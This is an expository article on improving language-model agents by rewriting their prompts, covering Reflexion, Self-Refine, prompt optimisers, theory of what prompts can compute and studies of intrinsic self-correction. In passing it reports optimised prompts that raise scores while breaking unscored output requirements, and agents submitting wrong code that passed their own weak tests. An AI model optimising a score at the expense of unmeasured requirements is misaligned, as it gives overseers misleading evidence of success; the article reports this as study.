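# Prompt-Only Self-Refinement of Language Model Agents: What Rewriting Prompts Can and Cannot Achieve

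## How an agent rewrites its own prompt

Prompt-only self-refinement is a method for improving an AI agent by repeatedly rewriting its prompt based on its past attempts, without changing the underlying model. The rewritten text can be an instruction, a plan for playing a game or a list of lessons. The method is called "self-refinement" because a language model usually does both the task and the rewriting.

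### Models, weights and prompts

A language model is a program that takes in text and continues it one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The continuation depends on the model's weights, the prompt, and some randomness in the choice of each token. The weights are the billions of numbers, adjusted during training, that turn an input into a prediction. The prompt is everything the model receives as input, including the question and any instructions, examples and documents. The context window is the limit on how much text the model can take into account at once.

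A model retains nothing between conversations by itself. If it fails at a task and tries again in a later conversation, it starts from the same weights and may well fail in the same way, unless software adds a note about the failure to the new prompt.

*Recursive Self-Improvement in AI* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,250 papers, defines an agent as a system that observes its surroundings (files, tool outputs, feedback), chooses an action, and repeats until it meets some stopping condition. A language model that answers once and stops is not an agent by this definition. The harness is everything around the model that makes it an agent, including prompts, tools, memory and control code. Prompt-only self-refinement edits the part of the harness that the model reads as text.

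The better-known ways of improving a model change its weights. In fine-tuning, engineers train the model further on examples of the output they want, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make such output more likely. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts tasks, each attempt receives a score, and the algorithm adjusts the weights to make the behaviour in high-scoring attempts more likely. Either way, the model keeps its new behaviour even when the prompt doesn't mention it. Rewriting the prompt leaves the weights unchanged, so deleting the new text restores the old behaviour.

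The method's advantage is that it needs no access to the model's weights, which are private for most commercial models, and it may need fewer attempts than reinforcement learning. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2026) point out in *GEPA* that reinforcement learning often takes thousands of attempts to teach a new task, partly because it reduces each attempt to a single number. A written comment that the answer was right but in the wrong date format gives the agent more to act on than a score of zero.

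### The loop

One pass through the loop is a round. In its full form a round has six steps:

1. Attempt. The solver, the model that does the task, works through a batch of tasks with the current text in its prompt.
2. Collect. Software records what the solver did and how each attempt turned out.
3. Diagnose. The proposer, the model that rewrites the solver's text, receives the current text and the records (often only the failures) and writes down what went wrong.
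4. Propose. The proposer writes one or more new versions of the text.
5. Score. The solver attempts a set of tasks with each new version.
6. Accept or reject. A rule compares the scores and picks the text for the next round.

The solver and the proposer may be the same model given two different prompts. Using a model to write prompts for itself or another model is also called metaprompting.

In symbols, let c be the text and x a task from the population of tasks the agent will face. Let s(c, x) be the score that the solver earns on task x with text c in its prompt. The quantity that matters is the expected score over all such tasks:

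f(c) = E[s(c, x)]

The goal is a text c with the highest possible f(c). Zhou, Muresanu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers*, set the problem up in this way for single instructions. Nobody can compute f(c), since most of those tasks lie in the future, so the loop works with an average over n tasks that it does have:

f̂(c) = [s(c, x₁) + … + s(c, xₙ)] / n

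These n tasks form the selection set. The proposer turns c into a candidate c′, and the simplest rule, greedy acceptance, replaces c with c′ whenever f̂(c′) is larger than f̂(c). Because the loop chooses text that does well on the selection set, an unbiased measurement needs a held-out set of tasks that played no part in rewriting or selection.

The update does not involve the solver's weights. Gao, Geng and colleagues (2025) make the same point in more general notation in *A Survey of Self-Evolving Agents*. They represent an agent as a combination of control flow, model, context and tools, and define a self-evolving strategy as any rule that produces the next combination from the current one, the record of an attempt and its feedback. Prompt-only self-refinement is the special case in which only the context changes.

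Self-refinement depends heavily on f̂ being close to f. With 20 tasks and a solver that gets about half of them right, the standard error of f̂ is about 11 percentage points, so a candidate that wins by one or two tasks may be no better.

*A Cross-Domain Evaluation of Prompting Techniques for Large Language Models* (2026) describes a simple version of the full loop. The experimenters split 100, 200 or 300 examples in half, using one half to find failures for the proposer to study and the other as the selection set. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, served as both solver and proposer. They instructed the proposer to analyse the wrong answers and revise the prompt without changing the task or the output format. The loop ran for at most three rounds, and they used a separate test set only once, to evaluate the final prompt.

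### Two rounds of an invented example

In an invented example, a small firm uses an agent to read supplier invoices and enter each payment's due date. The agent's starting prompt, c₀, is "Read the invoice and give the due date."

In round one, the solver processes ten invoices and gets six right. In three of the four recorded failures, the invoice has no due date, only the phrase "net 30", meaning payment within 30 days, and the solver copies the invoice date instead. In the fourth, it reads 3 April as 4 March on a British invoice. The proposer addresses the more common fault by writing c₁, which adds the instruction "If the invoice gives payment terms instead of a due date, add that number of days to the invoice date." On a selection set of 20 invoices, the solver gets 12 right with c₀ and 16 with c₁, so f̂ rises from 0.60 to 0.80 and the loop accepts c₁.

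In round two, the solver uses c₁ on ten new invoices and gets eight right. Both failures are British invoices, so the proposer writes c₂, which adds "Read all dates with the day first." This is a reasonable inference from the two failures, but it is a bad rule for this firm because most of its suppliers are American. On the selection set, c₂ gets 14 right and f̂ falls to 0.70, so the loop rejects c₂ and keeps c₁.

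The firm then tries both surviving texts on 50 invoices that the loop never touched. The solver gets 29 right (58%) with c₀ and 36 (72%) with c₁. The improvement is real, but it is 14 points, compared with 20 on the selection set. The solver could already add 30 days to a date, and the new sentence specified when to do it.

### Four things called self-refinement

Chen and colleagues complain that terms such as self-refine, self-reward, self-play and self-evolve hide large differences in what systems are designed to do. Even with the weights fixed, at least four procedures are called self-refinement, and they differ most in how long their effects last.

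The most modest form of self-refinement is revising one answer. The model writes a draft, criticises it and writes a better one, as in Self-Refine (2023). Gao and colleagues require a self-evolving agent's updates to have a persistent effect on how it acts. Revising a draft does not meet this requirement, because nothing carries over once the model has given its answer.

An agent can also retry a task with notes on its failure. The notes carry over to the next attempt, but they concern only that task and may consist of facts that are useless for any other.

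Rewriting an instruction that the solver will reuse on many tasks is harder, because a sentence that fixes one case can break another, as happened with the British dates above. The rewrite succeeds if the solver does better on tasks that nobody has tried yet.

Finally, an agent can accumulate lessons from task to task in a growing, organised set of notes in the solver's prompt, which some researchers call a playbook. *Generalizable Self-Evolving Memory for Automatic Prompt Optimization* (2026) distinguishes systems that store concrete past attempts for reuse from systems that reduce those attempts to general rules. *The Limits of Prompt-Based Self-Improvement in Language Model Agents* (2026), a Carnegie Mellon University thesis, studies a more demanding version of the problem, in which the agent meets each task only once, as it would in a deployment where actions have lasting consequences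 and a retry may be impossible.

A high success rate means different things across these procedures. An agent that solves nearly every task by its tenth try has shown that it can use notes about a task when it retries that task. Many reported gains do not measure whether the agent would do better on a new task.

### Reflexion

The best-known system for retrying a task with notes is Reflexion, which Shinn, Berman and colleagues (2023) described as reinforcement through language instead of through weights. An actor (the solver) attempts the task, and an evaluator scores the attempt. If the attempt failed, a self-reflection model (the proposer) uses the transcript, the score and any earlier notes to write a short first-person note about what went wrong and what to do next time. The note goes into a memory that is included in the actor's prompt on the next try. The memory holds one to three notes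 because context windows were short at the time.

One published transcript comes from ALFWorld, a set of household tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands. The task was to examine a mug with a desk lamp. On the first attempt, the solver opened drawers one after another, found the mug on desk 1, and picked it up. The environment had listed the lamp on the same desk, but the solver went to look for it on desk 2, twice tried to use a lamp that was not there, and failed. The proposer then wrote that the solver should have looked for the lamp first, that the lamp was on desk 1, and that the solver would go there next time. On the second attempt, the solver went to desk 1, took the mug, and switched on the lamp.

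The note's general lesson, to look for the lamp before the mug, is dubious because both objects were in the same place. The help probably came from knowing that location, which would be useless in another room.

Shinn and colleagues tested a GPT-3 agent on 134 ALFWorld tasks. Over 12 trials it completed 130 of them, counting a task as solved once any attempt had succeeded. An agent that retried without notes stopped improving between the sixth and seventh trials. The evaluator was a crude rule that ended an attempt when the agent got the same response to the same action more than three times or took more than 30 actions.

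An agent with a search tool attempted 100 questions from HotPotQA, which require combining facts from several Wikipedia articles. Retrying failed questions with written reflections on earlier attempts raised its accuracy from 39% to 51% with GPT-4 and from 30% to 55% with the older text-davinci-003. After each attempt, the software compared the answer with the correct one and told the agent whether it had failed, which a user who does not already know the answer cannot do. Only failed questions were retried, so the score could not go down. The comparison is still informative, because agents that had the same retries but no reflections solved none of the questions they had first failed. Agents with reflections also scored 8 points higher than agents that saw only the raw transcript of their last attempt.

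For programming, the agent wrote its own tests and used them as the evaluator. On HumanEval, a set of 164 short Python problems, accuracy rose from GPT-4's 80% to 91%. On MBPP, a similar set, it fell from 80% to 77%. Shinn and colleagues traced the difference to the tests. Programs that passed all the agent's tests were still wrong 1.4% of the time on HumanEval and 16.3% of the time on MBPP. In those cases the agent stopped early and submitted them.

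They also took the system apart, on the 50 hardest HumanEval problems translated into the language Rust:

| Version (GPT-4, 2023) | Problems solved, of 50 |
|---|---|
| Single attempt | 30 |
| Reflection without tests | 26 |
| Tests without reflection | 30 |
| Tests and reflection | 34 |

Reflection without tests made results worse, apparently because the agent could not tell when its program was already correct and kept editing it. Each of these differences is only four problems, so the table is at most weak evidence.

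Two other experiments produced no gain. On WebShop, a simulated online store, the researchers stopped after four trials of 100 shopping requests because the agent showed no sign of improving and its notes were unhelpful. With starchat-beta, a much weaker model, HumanEval accuracy was 26% both with and without Reflexion. Shinn and colleagues concluded that only stronger models can usefully correct themselves, and expected the method to improve as models did. Researchers still build on the design. *Increasing Resilience of Smart Home Agents* (2026) describes a home-automation agent with a Reflexion memory of three notes, but does not repeat the 2023 benchmarks on current models.

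### Three questions to ask of any system

Reflexion leaves out the last two steps of the full loop. It adds every note to the solver's memory without scoring it first, and drops the oldest note when the memory is full. Systems with similar names differ in what text the loop edits, where the feedback comes from, and what decides whether an edit stays, so it is more useful to compare them on these points than by name.

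| Procedure | Text that changes | Typical feedback | What decides whether an edit stays |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revising one answer | The draft | The model's own criticism | Usually nothing; the new draft replaces the old |
| Retrying one task | A few notes on the failure | Task success, a simple rule, or self-written tests | Nothing; notes go in until the memory is full |
| Rewriting an instruction | An instruction for many tasks | Scores on tasks with known answers | A comparison on the selection set |
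| Accumulating lessons | A playbook | Task results, or the model's view of them | Varies, from automatic merging to human review |

The column on feedback probably matters most. Outside feedback is information about success from a source other than the model, such as a game score, a test result or a correct answer. Self-judgement is the model's own estimate of how well it did. Chen and colleagues rank the available signals from formal proof checkers down to unaided self-assessment, and observe that published systems improve more when they use higher-ranked signals. Their evidence is a literature survey rather than a controlled experiment, but the Rust table fits the same pattern, as does MBPP, where feedback was available but unreliable.

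### Origins and present use

In 2022, Zhou and colleagues developed an early method for automatic prompt search by language models. They showed a model a few pairs of inputs and outputs, asked it to guess the instruction that connected them, scored the guesses and kept the best. On 24 small language tasks with InstructGPT, the instructions found this way had an average score of 0.81 (leaving out the best and worst quarters of results), compared with 0.75 for instructions that people had written. They also tried further rounds in which the model wrote variants of the best instructions so far, but the top score mostly stayed the same, and they made a single round the default.

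Self-Refine and Reflexion followed in 2023. According to Chen and colleagues, they established the cycle of generating, criticising and revising. *ReCreate* (2026) sorts work on self-evolving agents into several lines of research. One expands an agent's set of tools. Another searches for better prompts and instructions, and more recently revises them using the long transcripts that agents produce. A third deals with what an agent should store, revise and discard in its memory.

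In the core of Chen and colleagues' collection, new papers on self-improvement rose from single digits per quarter in early 2024 to roughly 500 in the second quarter of 2026. Much of that work concerns training, and some concerns recursive self-improvement. Weng (2026) notes in *Harness Engineering for Self-Improvement* that the phrase can refer to a model that rewrites its own weights or, more broadly, to one that improves the training pipeline and deployment system behind its successor. A prompt loop is much more limited, and Chen and colleagues would call it bounded self-refinement as long as it improves a system against a fixed, external standard. Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) add in another survey, *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, that repeated optimisation is recursive improvement only if the gains make the system better at producing further gains.

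It is harder to say how many working agents use such loops. The best evidence comes from *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025), which surveyed and interviewed the builders of deployed agents between April and November 2025. Of the 53 deployed agents for which it had an answer, 34% used prompts written by hand, 45% used prompts that people had drafted with a model's help, and only 9%, about five agents, used an automatic prompt optimiser. Of the 20 teams interviewed at length, 14 relied on prompting without any weight tuning, but only one of the 20 had explored letting software rewrite its prompts.

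The teams said they wanted methods they could control and understand, and that let them iterate quickly. A more basic obstacle may be that 15 of the 20 teams interviewed had no benchmark set for their agent and relied on user feedback and live comparisons. Without a set of tasks that software can score, there is no f̂ and little basis for accepting or rejecting a rewritten prompt. The sample leans towards the researchers' own professional networks, and Pan and colleagues warn against treating the percentages as fixed estimates.

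Since then the large vendors have begun to sell or document the loop. In May 2026 Anthropic launched a feature it calls "dreaming", as SiliconANGLE reported in *Anthropic is letting Claude agents ‘dream’* (2026). This scheduled process reviews an agent's past sessions, extracts patterns such as recurring mistakes, and edits the agent's memory. According to Anthropic's *New in Claude Managed Agents* (2026), customers can accept the edits automatically or review them first. OpenAI published a recipe for an "agent improvement loop" in the same month, and Salesforce describes a "frozen-weight self-improvement loop" that includes a human input stage. The developers of GEPA, an open-source prompt optimiser, report more than 50 production uses, at companies including Shopify, Databricks and Dropbox. These are the sellers' and developers' own accounts. They show that the tools are available and that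 some well-known firms use them, but not what share of agents is involved.

In production, automatic rewriting may mostly save labour. *A Single Rewrite Suffices* (2026) reports on a deployed agent with nine skills, whose written descriptions people had tuned by hand. On average, the automatically rewritten descriptions performed within a fraction of a percent of the hand-tuned ones and did not beat them. The researchers timed both methods on only one skill, which took a specialist 120 minutes and the automated pipeline 3.8 minutes.

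## What new text can change in a model whose weights stay fixed

A common objection to prompt-only self-refinement is that it can only draw out abilities the model already has, which researchers call elicitation. The argument has three premises. First, the weights determine what a model can do, so fixed weights mean a fixed set of possible behaviours. Second, a prompt only selects one behaviour from that set. Third, a proposer about as capable as the solver can write down only what both already know. If all three are true, rewriting prompts can uncover a skill that a poor prompt left unused, but can do nothing more.

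With the weights fixed, each text has an expected score, so by definition no prompt-rewriting loop can beat the highest expected score among the texts that fit in the context window. How much this limit matters depends on how high it is and how easily a loop can find a text that scores close to it.

### What a prompt can make a fixed model compute

The best evidence for the objection comes from analysis of transformers, the neural networks behind most language models. A transformer processes text in layers. In each layer, it updates its representation of every token by mixing in information from other tokens, and the share it takes from each is called attention. *When Do Prompting and Prefix-Tuning Work?* (Petrov, Torr and Bibi, 2023) analyses prefix-tuning, which places freely chosen vectors, instead of words, in front of the input at every layer. A prefix can do anything an ordinary prompt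 in the same position can, so its limits also apply to prompts.

Let Aᵢⱼ be the attention that token i gives to token j, and let tᵢ be the layer's output at token i. If a prefix of one vector takes a share αᵢ of the attention, the new values are:

A′ᵢⱼ = (1 − αᵢ) Aᵢⱼ

t′ᵢ = (1 − αᵢ) tᵢ + αᵢ v

Here v depends only on the prefix. The prefix reduces the attention to all other tokens by the same proportion and pushes the output in a fixed direction. If the layer attends more to small numbers than to large ones without the prefix, it still does with the prefix.

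Petrov and colleagues then showed the consequences in very small transformers. One had learned to sort digits in ascending order with 91% accuracy. Retraining all its weights to sort in descending order gave 85% accuracy on that task, but the best prefix gave 0%. Another had learned four tasks (sorting up, sorting down, adding one, adding two) with nothing to indicate which one to perform, and got each right about a quarter of the time. A prefix raised accuracy on the chosen task to 90–98%. In a deeper model, a prefix achieved 93% accuracy on a task the model had never seen, sorting upwards and then adding one, but only 1% on counting how often each digit occurs. A weight change with the same number of adjustable values reached 92% on the counting task, so having too few adjustable values does not explain the prefix's failure.

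These results fit the elicitation argument almost perfectly, but the models were tiny. The formulas describe a single layer, and changing one layer's output can change what the next layer attends to. *PrefixMemory-Tuning* (2025) reports that prefixes can significantly alter attention patterns in full-sized language models, and that longer prefixes alter them more. Petrov and colleagues left open how far their limits apply to large models, which have far more skills to combine than the tiny models' four operations on digits. Their follow-up, *Prompting a Pretrained Transformer Can Be a Universal Approximator* (2024), proves that for some choices of weights, a prefix can make a transformer approximate any function from sequences to sequences.

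Qiu, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Ask, and it shall be given*, prove something similar for prompts made of ordinary tokens. They construct one finite transformer and show that, for every function a computer can compute, some prompt makes the transformer compute it on every input. The prompt is a program in a very small language, with instructions to move along one of two tapes, write a 0 or a 1, jump to another instruction, or halt. The transformer carries out one instruction at a time and writes each step into its output, so it can reconstruct the contents of the tapes from what it has written. It can't have memorised the functions, because there are infinitely many of them.

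The theorem relies on generous assumptions about length, precision and attention. A computation that takes t steps on a Turing machine (the standard mathematical model of a computer) may need on the order of t log t written steps, and the transcript can grow without limit. The basic proof assumes exact arithmetic, while a refined version needs a number of bits that grows with log(n + t), where n is the input length. The proof also assumes that attention goes entirely to the best-matching tokens, whereas real models spread it out. Most importantly, Qiu and colleagues chose the weights themselves, so the theorem does not show that a model trained on text would follow such prompts.

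Two experiments with existing language models come closer to that. Schuurmans, Dai and Zanini (2024), in *Autoregressive Large Language Models are Computationally Universal*, found a single prompt that made Gemini 1.5 Pro correctly apply all 2,027 rules of a symbol-rewriting system that can simulate any computer. Lewandowski, Machado and Schuurmans (2026), in *Universal computation is intrinsic to language model decoding*, did the same for a Llama 4 model with a system of 1,857 rules. In both cases the model always picks its most likely token, and a window moves along a string of text that serves as memory and can grow without limit. Lewandowski and colleagues also got networks with random, untrained weights to apply all the rules, using a learned code for the symbols. They conclude that training makes a model easier to program but does not expand what it can compute.

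Fixed weights limit what a model can do, but for some current models the possible behaviours include running any algorithm, given enough text to work in. The practical limits are finding the right prompt and carrying out what it describes within a reasonable number of tokens.

*On the Capability and Limitation of Hard Prompt* (Yu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) shows that finding the best text prompt for a given transformer and set of tasks is NP-hard, which means that nobody knows an efficient method that always works. A loop that tries a few rewrites per round therefore has no guarantee of getting near the best prompt's performance. The paper also shows that a prompt's average effect per token shrinks towards zero when the answer is much longer than the prompt. If the prompt is much longer than the answer, the model tends to give the same answer to every question of the same length that ends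 in the same token. A prompt whose length is proportional to the answer's can avoid both problems, at least in some transformers.

Yu and colleagues point out that none of this contradicts Qiu's theorem, which concerns a purpose-built transformer. Their results hold only for sufficiently extreme prompt lengths, and they don't say at what lengths the results begin to apply to a particular commercial model. The result on short prompts is also easy to overinterpret, because an instruction that affects only the first few tokens hardly changes the average, but those tokens may determine whether the model works through the problem or guesses.

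Whether a prompt merely selects a behaviour depends on the model. In the sorting experiments, the prefix only picks one of four skills. In Qiu's construction, the prompt is a program, so "selection" is a poor description of what it does. *Understanding Prompt Tuning and In-Context Learning via Meta-Learning* (2025) shows that a network trained to predict flips of coins with any possible bias cannot be prompted to adapt optimally to a coin that has one of two particular biases. Sample flips in the prompt act as evidence. A few flips leave a broad range of biases plausible and many point to a single bias, but no sequence leaves exactly two candidates. A language model could read a sentence stating the two biases, which the coin network couldn't, so the example mainly shows how narrow training limits what a prompt can do.

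### Where new facts come from

In a full loop, a proposer can write more than it already knows because it also reads records of what happened when the solver acted. A lost game is evidence about the opponent, an error message may name a field that a tool requires, and a web search can return documentation published after the model's training ended. This information need not be in either model's weights.

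Records can also contain facts about the solver. Lewandowski and colleagues found their Llama prompt with an automated trial-and-error loop that combined a description of the task with the rules the model had just failed to apply, so nobody had to know in advance which rules those would be.

Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *When Correct Isn't Usable*, give a more practical example. They had models solve school arithmetic problems and return the answers in JSON, a structured format that other software can read. The first prompt was a short handwritten request for JSON, composed without looking at any output. GPT-4o solved 95.7% of the 1,319 test problems correctly, but it wrapped every answer in code-block markers, so the receiving program rejected them all. The proposer, Claude Sonnet 4.5, saw these failures and rewrote the prompt three times. On average over five runs, 95.2% of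 answers were then both correct and usable.

The proposer's ability still matters. Galeone and colleagues tested two proposers with Llama 3.1-8B as the solver. With Sonnet 4.5 as the proposer, usable correct answers rose from 44% with the handwritten prompt to 84%. When they replaced Sonnet with the weaker Claude 3 Haiku, which had access to the same kind of evidence, the average fell to 61%, and the standard deviation between runs rose from under 1 percentage point to about 22. The researchers work for the company that developed this optimiser, and all the solvers they tested date from 2024.

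The premise is much stronger for a loop without outside feedback, since the proposer can only rearrange and extend the information it already has. This may still be useful, because a model could do a long calculation once and store the result so that the solver doesn't have to repeat it on every task. But the loop can't obtain an arbitrary fact about the world through reasoning alone.

### Knowing a strategy and carrying it out

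A solver can have a correct strategy in its prompt and still fail. More advice helps if the solver lacked a fact or misunderstood the task, but may do nothing if it cannot reliably perform the steps. *Meta-TTL* (2026) trains the instructions given to a proposer, and one of the learned instructions makes much the same distinction. If a solver repeats a forbidden action, the proposer should "diagnose guidance-compliance failure rather than repeating the same advice."

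**A misread output format** is the easiest case. GPT-4o could already do the arithmetic and write plain JSON, but the prompt did not specify precisely enough what the receiving program would accept. About 95% of its answers were correct both before and after the rewrite, so nearly all of the gain came from the format. Better text should help here because the missing instruction is short and easy to follow.

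However, it helps only if the score includes the format. *Do Prompt Optimizers Break Requirements They Are Not Scored On?* (2026) tested three optimisers on questions that require combining several facts. The optimised prompts scored higher and still told the model to output only JSON, but they also encouraged it to reason in writing first. The share of outputs with reasoning before the JSON, which a strict program would reject, rose from 3% with the original prompt to between 26% and 62%, depending on the optimiser.

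**An undocumented tool** is also a good case for rewriting, provided that the solver can try the tool and see the result. Suppose a booking tool requires a room's internal code and rejects its name. The solver already knows how to fill in a field, but it cannot work out the code by reasoning. An informative error message might reveal the code, and a line in the prompt can then prevent the mistake on every later task. If the tool instead silently books the wrong room, the records contain no sign of an error, and the proposer may confidently write down a false rule.

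An agent can learn **an opponent's hidden preference** from play in much the same way, as the game-playing system MEMO did by keeping notes between games. If a negotiating partner repeatedly gives up money for an earlier delivery date, a note to offer early delivery gives the model new information that is easy to use. The note helps as long as the agent faces the same partner or others who want the same thing, but it may do harm against a partner who wants something else. The more general lesson, to find out early what the other side values, was probably already in the model.

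**Looking many moves ahead** is different because the solver may know exactly what to do but be unable to do enough of it. In 2048, a puzzle in which the player slides numbered tiles to merge equal ones, each turn offers up to four moves. After the move, a new tile, either a 2 or a 4, appears in an empty cell. With six empty cells, a turn has up to 48 outcomes, and three such turns have up to about 110,000. A prompt can tell the solver to think three turns ahead, but the solver still has to examine those positions itself.

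Text can still replace some of the search with a rule of thumb, such as keeping the largest tile in a corner. In *Merge and Conquer* (2025), Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote strategies of this kind between batches of games, and GPT-4o applied them move by move. Text can also be used to make the solver write out the most promising lines of play. Qiu's transformer gets its power from writing out steps in this way, but the number of steps grows with the size of the search. Newer models that reason at length before each move can probably look further ahead than GPT-4o could. For a deep search, having the model write a program is more sensible, as the agents in *Values Shape What Self-Improving Coding Agents Build* (2026) do for the same game.

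**Long arithmetic without tools** has a similar problem, although there is only one line of calculation to follow. Every capable model has been trained on explanations of long multiplication, so explaining it again adds little knowledge. An instruction to write down each digit and carry may help a great deal, because it gives the model more steps in which to compute. But the model can still make errors in those steps. If each step is correct with probability p, and errors are independent, a calculation of n steps is correct with probability pⁿ. Long multiplication of two 20-digit numbers takes 400 single-digit products, before any additions. All 400 are correct about 2% of the time if p = 0.99, and about 67% of the time if p = 0.999.

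Better text can raise p somewhat by making the layout clearer, and it can add a check that catches some errors. But it can't raise p to any value the proposer wants, because p depends mostly on the weights. This is an inference from the theory and simple probability, and a sufficiently reliable model would make the problem disappear at any given length. So for lookahead and arithmetic, the elicitation argument is roughly right about what advice can do, even though its premise about fixed weights rules out very little in theory.

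### Does self-improvement need self-knowledge?

Zhang, Yuan and Zhang (2026), in *Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models*, conjecture that a system can keep improving itself only if it can simulate its own operation and use an adequate description of itself to decide what to change. They call this the introspection threshold. Below it, they expect improvement to stall, degrade or depend on outside help.

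The idea comes from the mathematician John von Neumann, who studied machines that build other machines. He argued that machines below a certain level of complexity can build only machines simpler than themselves, while those above it can build machines that are as complex as themselves or more so. His self-copying machine carried a description of itself, which it both followed as building instructions and copied.

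Zhang and colleagues construct a software counterpart from Kleene's second recursion theorem, a standard result which guarantees that programs can work with their own source code. Their program simulates itself for at most T steps, evaluates the result and outputs a modified version. In their notation, with f_T for the simulation, V for the evaluation, M for the modification and φ_ω for what program ω computes:

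φ_ω ≃ φ_M(V(f_T(ω)))

Running ω thus has the same effect as running the modified program that this process produces from ω's own code. They prove that such programs exist, and that a finite, self-contained program that can direct changes to every part of itself must contain a description of itself and a way to interpret it.

That supports a claim about complete self-modification, which is much more than a prompt loop attempts. The loop changes only the text, and the proposer can read all of it. The proposer can't reliably predict how the solver will respond to a new version, so the loop runs the solver and scores the result. If the score comes from a game or a test, the loop is not self-contained. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their theorems do not establish where current models stand relative to the threshold, and that even a program above it might not get better at anything, because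 improvement depends on how the program evaluates and modifies itself.

The evidence is mixed on how accurately models can predict and describe their own behaviour. Among the studies that Zhang and colleagues review, Binder and colleagues (2025) found that a model predicted its own behaviour better than a second model trained to predict it, which suggests that the first model had some access to information about itself that the second lacked. Song and colleagues (2025) compared 21 models' statements about language with the probabilities those models assigned, and found no such advantage. Other studies in the review found that models can often estimate whether they will answer correctly, but that flawed reflection can reinforce their mistakes.

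Zhang and colleagues also cite the tendency of self-improvement loops to stop improving after a few rounds. A threshold could explain this, but so could noisy feedback, records that held no new facts, or a solver that could not carry out better advice. A proper test would compare models that differ in how well they predict their own behaviour, with the tasks, feedback and general ability kept as similar as possible. Zhang and colleagues collected no new data, so the threshold remains a conjecture.

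## Whether a model can correct its own answers

The simplest test of a model's self-knowledge is to have it answer a question, review the answer and answer again. Researchers call this intrinsic self-correction when the model gets no new information in between. Without outside feedback, longer-lasting kinds of self-refinement depend on the same self-knowledge, because a proposer that can't tell right answers from wrong ones can't reliably diagnose what the solver did.

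### Self-Refine

The standard procedure comes from *Self-Refine*, in which Madaan, Tandon and colleagues (2023) used one model with three prompts, each containing a few worked examples:

1. The first prompt asks the model for a draft.
2. The second shows it the task and the draft, and asks for feedback that names a specific fault and proposes a concrete change.
3. The third shows it the task with all earlier drafts and feedback, and asks for a new draft.
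4. Steps 2 and 3 repeat until the feedback contains a signal to stop, or for at most four rounds.

In one example, the model drafts a program that adds the numbers from 1 to N one at a time. In its feedback, the model notes that the loop is slow and suggests the formula N(N + 1)/2, which it uses in the next draft.

Madaan and colleagues tested self-refinement on seven tasks with GPT-3.5, ChatGPT and GPT-4. The largest gains were on tasks with many acceptable answers. In dialogue, judges preferred GPT-4's refined reply to its first draft in about 75% of comparisons. When GPT-4 had to write a text using 20 to 30 given concepts, its coverage score rose from 15% to 45%. The share of programs it sped up rose from 27% to 36%. On school maths problems, GPT-4's accuracy rose only from 92.9% to 93.1%, and GPT-3.5's stayed at 64.1%.

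The maths result arose because ChatGPT's feedback on 94% of the answers was that everything looked good, which gave the model nothing to revise. When an outside source told the model which answers were wrong, the gain rose to more than 5 points. Madaan and colleagues also read 35 failures in maths and code optimisation. In 33% of them the feedback put the error in the wrong place, and in 61% it proposed an unsuitable fix. The model mishandled good feedback in only 6%.

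Part of the gain on the concepts task came from a clearer requirement in the feedback step, not from self-correction. The original prompt did not clearly require the text to include every concept, whereas the feedback step had the model check for missing ones. Huang, Chen and colleagues (*Large Language Models Cannot Self-Correct Reasoning Yet*, 2023) added the requirement to the first prompt. GPT-3.5's first drafts then scored 81.8%, above the 67.0% that Madaan and colleagues had reported for ChatGPT after refinement. Refining these better drafts lowered the score to 75.1%. Putting the requirement in the first prompt worked better and took less computation than having the model discover the omission on every task.

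### Reasoning without the correct answers

Huang and colleagues mainly studied reasoning. In their procedure, the model answered, reviewed its answer for problems, and answered again, for up to two rounds. Some earlier work, including Reflexion's HotPotQA experiment, had used the correct answers to decide when to stop revising, so the model never revised an answer that was already right. Huang and colleagues ran their procedure both with and without this stopping rule.

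| Model (2023) and test | Questions | First answer | Round 1 | Round 2 | With correct labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5, GSM8K (school maths) | 1,319 | 75.9% | 75.1% | 74.7% | 84.3% |
| GPT-3.5, CommonSenseQA | 1,221 | 75.8% | 38.1% | 41.8% | 89.7% |
| GPT-3.5, HotpotQA | 100 | 26.0% | 25.0% | 25.0% | 29.0% |
| GPT-4, GSM8K | 200 | 95.5% | 91.5% | 89.0% | 97.5% |
| GPT-4, CommonSenseQA | 200 | 82.0% | 79.5% | 80.0% | 85.5% |
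| GPT-4, HotpotQA | 100 | 49.0% | 49.0% | 43.0% | 59.0% |
| Llama-2-70B, GSM8K | 200 | 62.0% | 43.5% | 36.5% | not tested |

No model improved without labels. GPT-3.5's collapse on CommonSenseQA, a multiple-choice test, probably reflects the prompt more than the model's reasoning. The wrong options often look relevant, and asking the model to find problems with its answer hints that it should pick another. The gain with labels on this test is also less impressive than it looks, because a model told that its answer is wrong can eliminate the remaining options one by one.

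The wording of the review prompt mattered for GPT-4-Turbo too. Its first answers on GSM8K were 91.5% correct, and one round of review lowered that to 88%, 90% or 91%, depending on the prompt.

Huang and colleagues also compared a debate between copies of GPT-3.5 with a majority vote over independent answers from the same model on GSM8K. With nine responses each, the debate reached 83.0% accuracy and the vote reached 88.2%. A revision method that beats a single answer may therefore still do worse than a vote that uses the same number of responses.

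### Checking a plan

Self-correction seems more likely to work in planning, because checking a plan is mechanical. In Blocksworld, the model must rearrange stacks of blocks by moving one block at a time. A checker only has to follow the moves and confirm that each is legal and that the last one reaches the goal.

GPT-4 was bad at checking its own plans. In *Can Large Language Models Really Improve by Self-critiquing Their Own Plans?*, Valmeekam, Marquez and Kambhampati (2023) tested it on 100 Blocksworld problems. GPT-4 solved 40 in one attempt, 55 when it criticised its own plans for up to 15 rounds, and 88 when an exact checking program criticised them instead. It had approved 38 of the 45 invalid plans that remained at the end of the self-critique runs.

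That 84% error rate overstates how often GPT-4 wrongly approves a typical bad plan, because the loop stops at the first approval, which makes wrongly approved plans overrepresented in the sample. In a later test by the same group, GPT-4 approved 64 of 345 invalid plans, or 19%. Even at that rate, a checker given 15 bad plans in a row will approve at least one about 95% of the time, if its errors are independent.

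*On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models* (Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati, 2024) later extended the comparison to four tasks with 100 problems each. In Game of 24, the solver must combine four numbers to make 24. In graph colouring, it must colour the points of a network so that no two connected points match. The other two tasks are Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld, which is the same task with misleading names for the actions.

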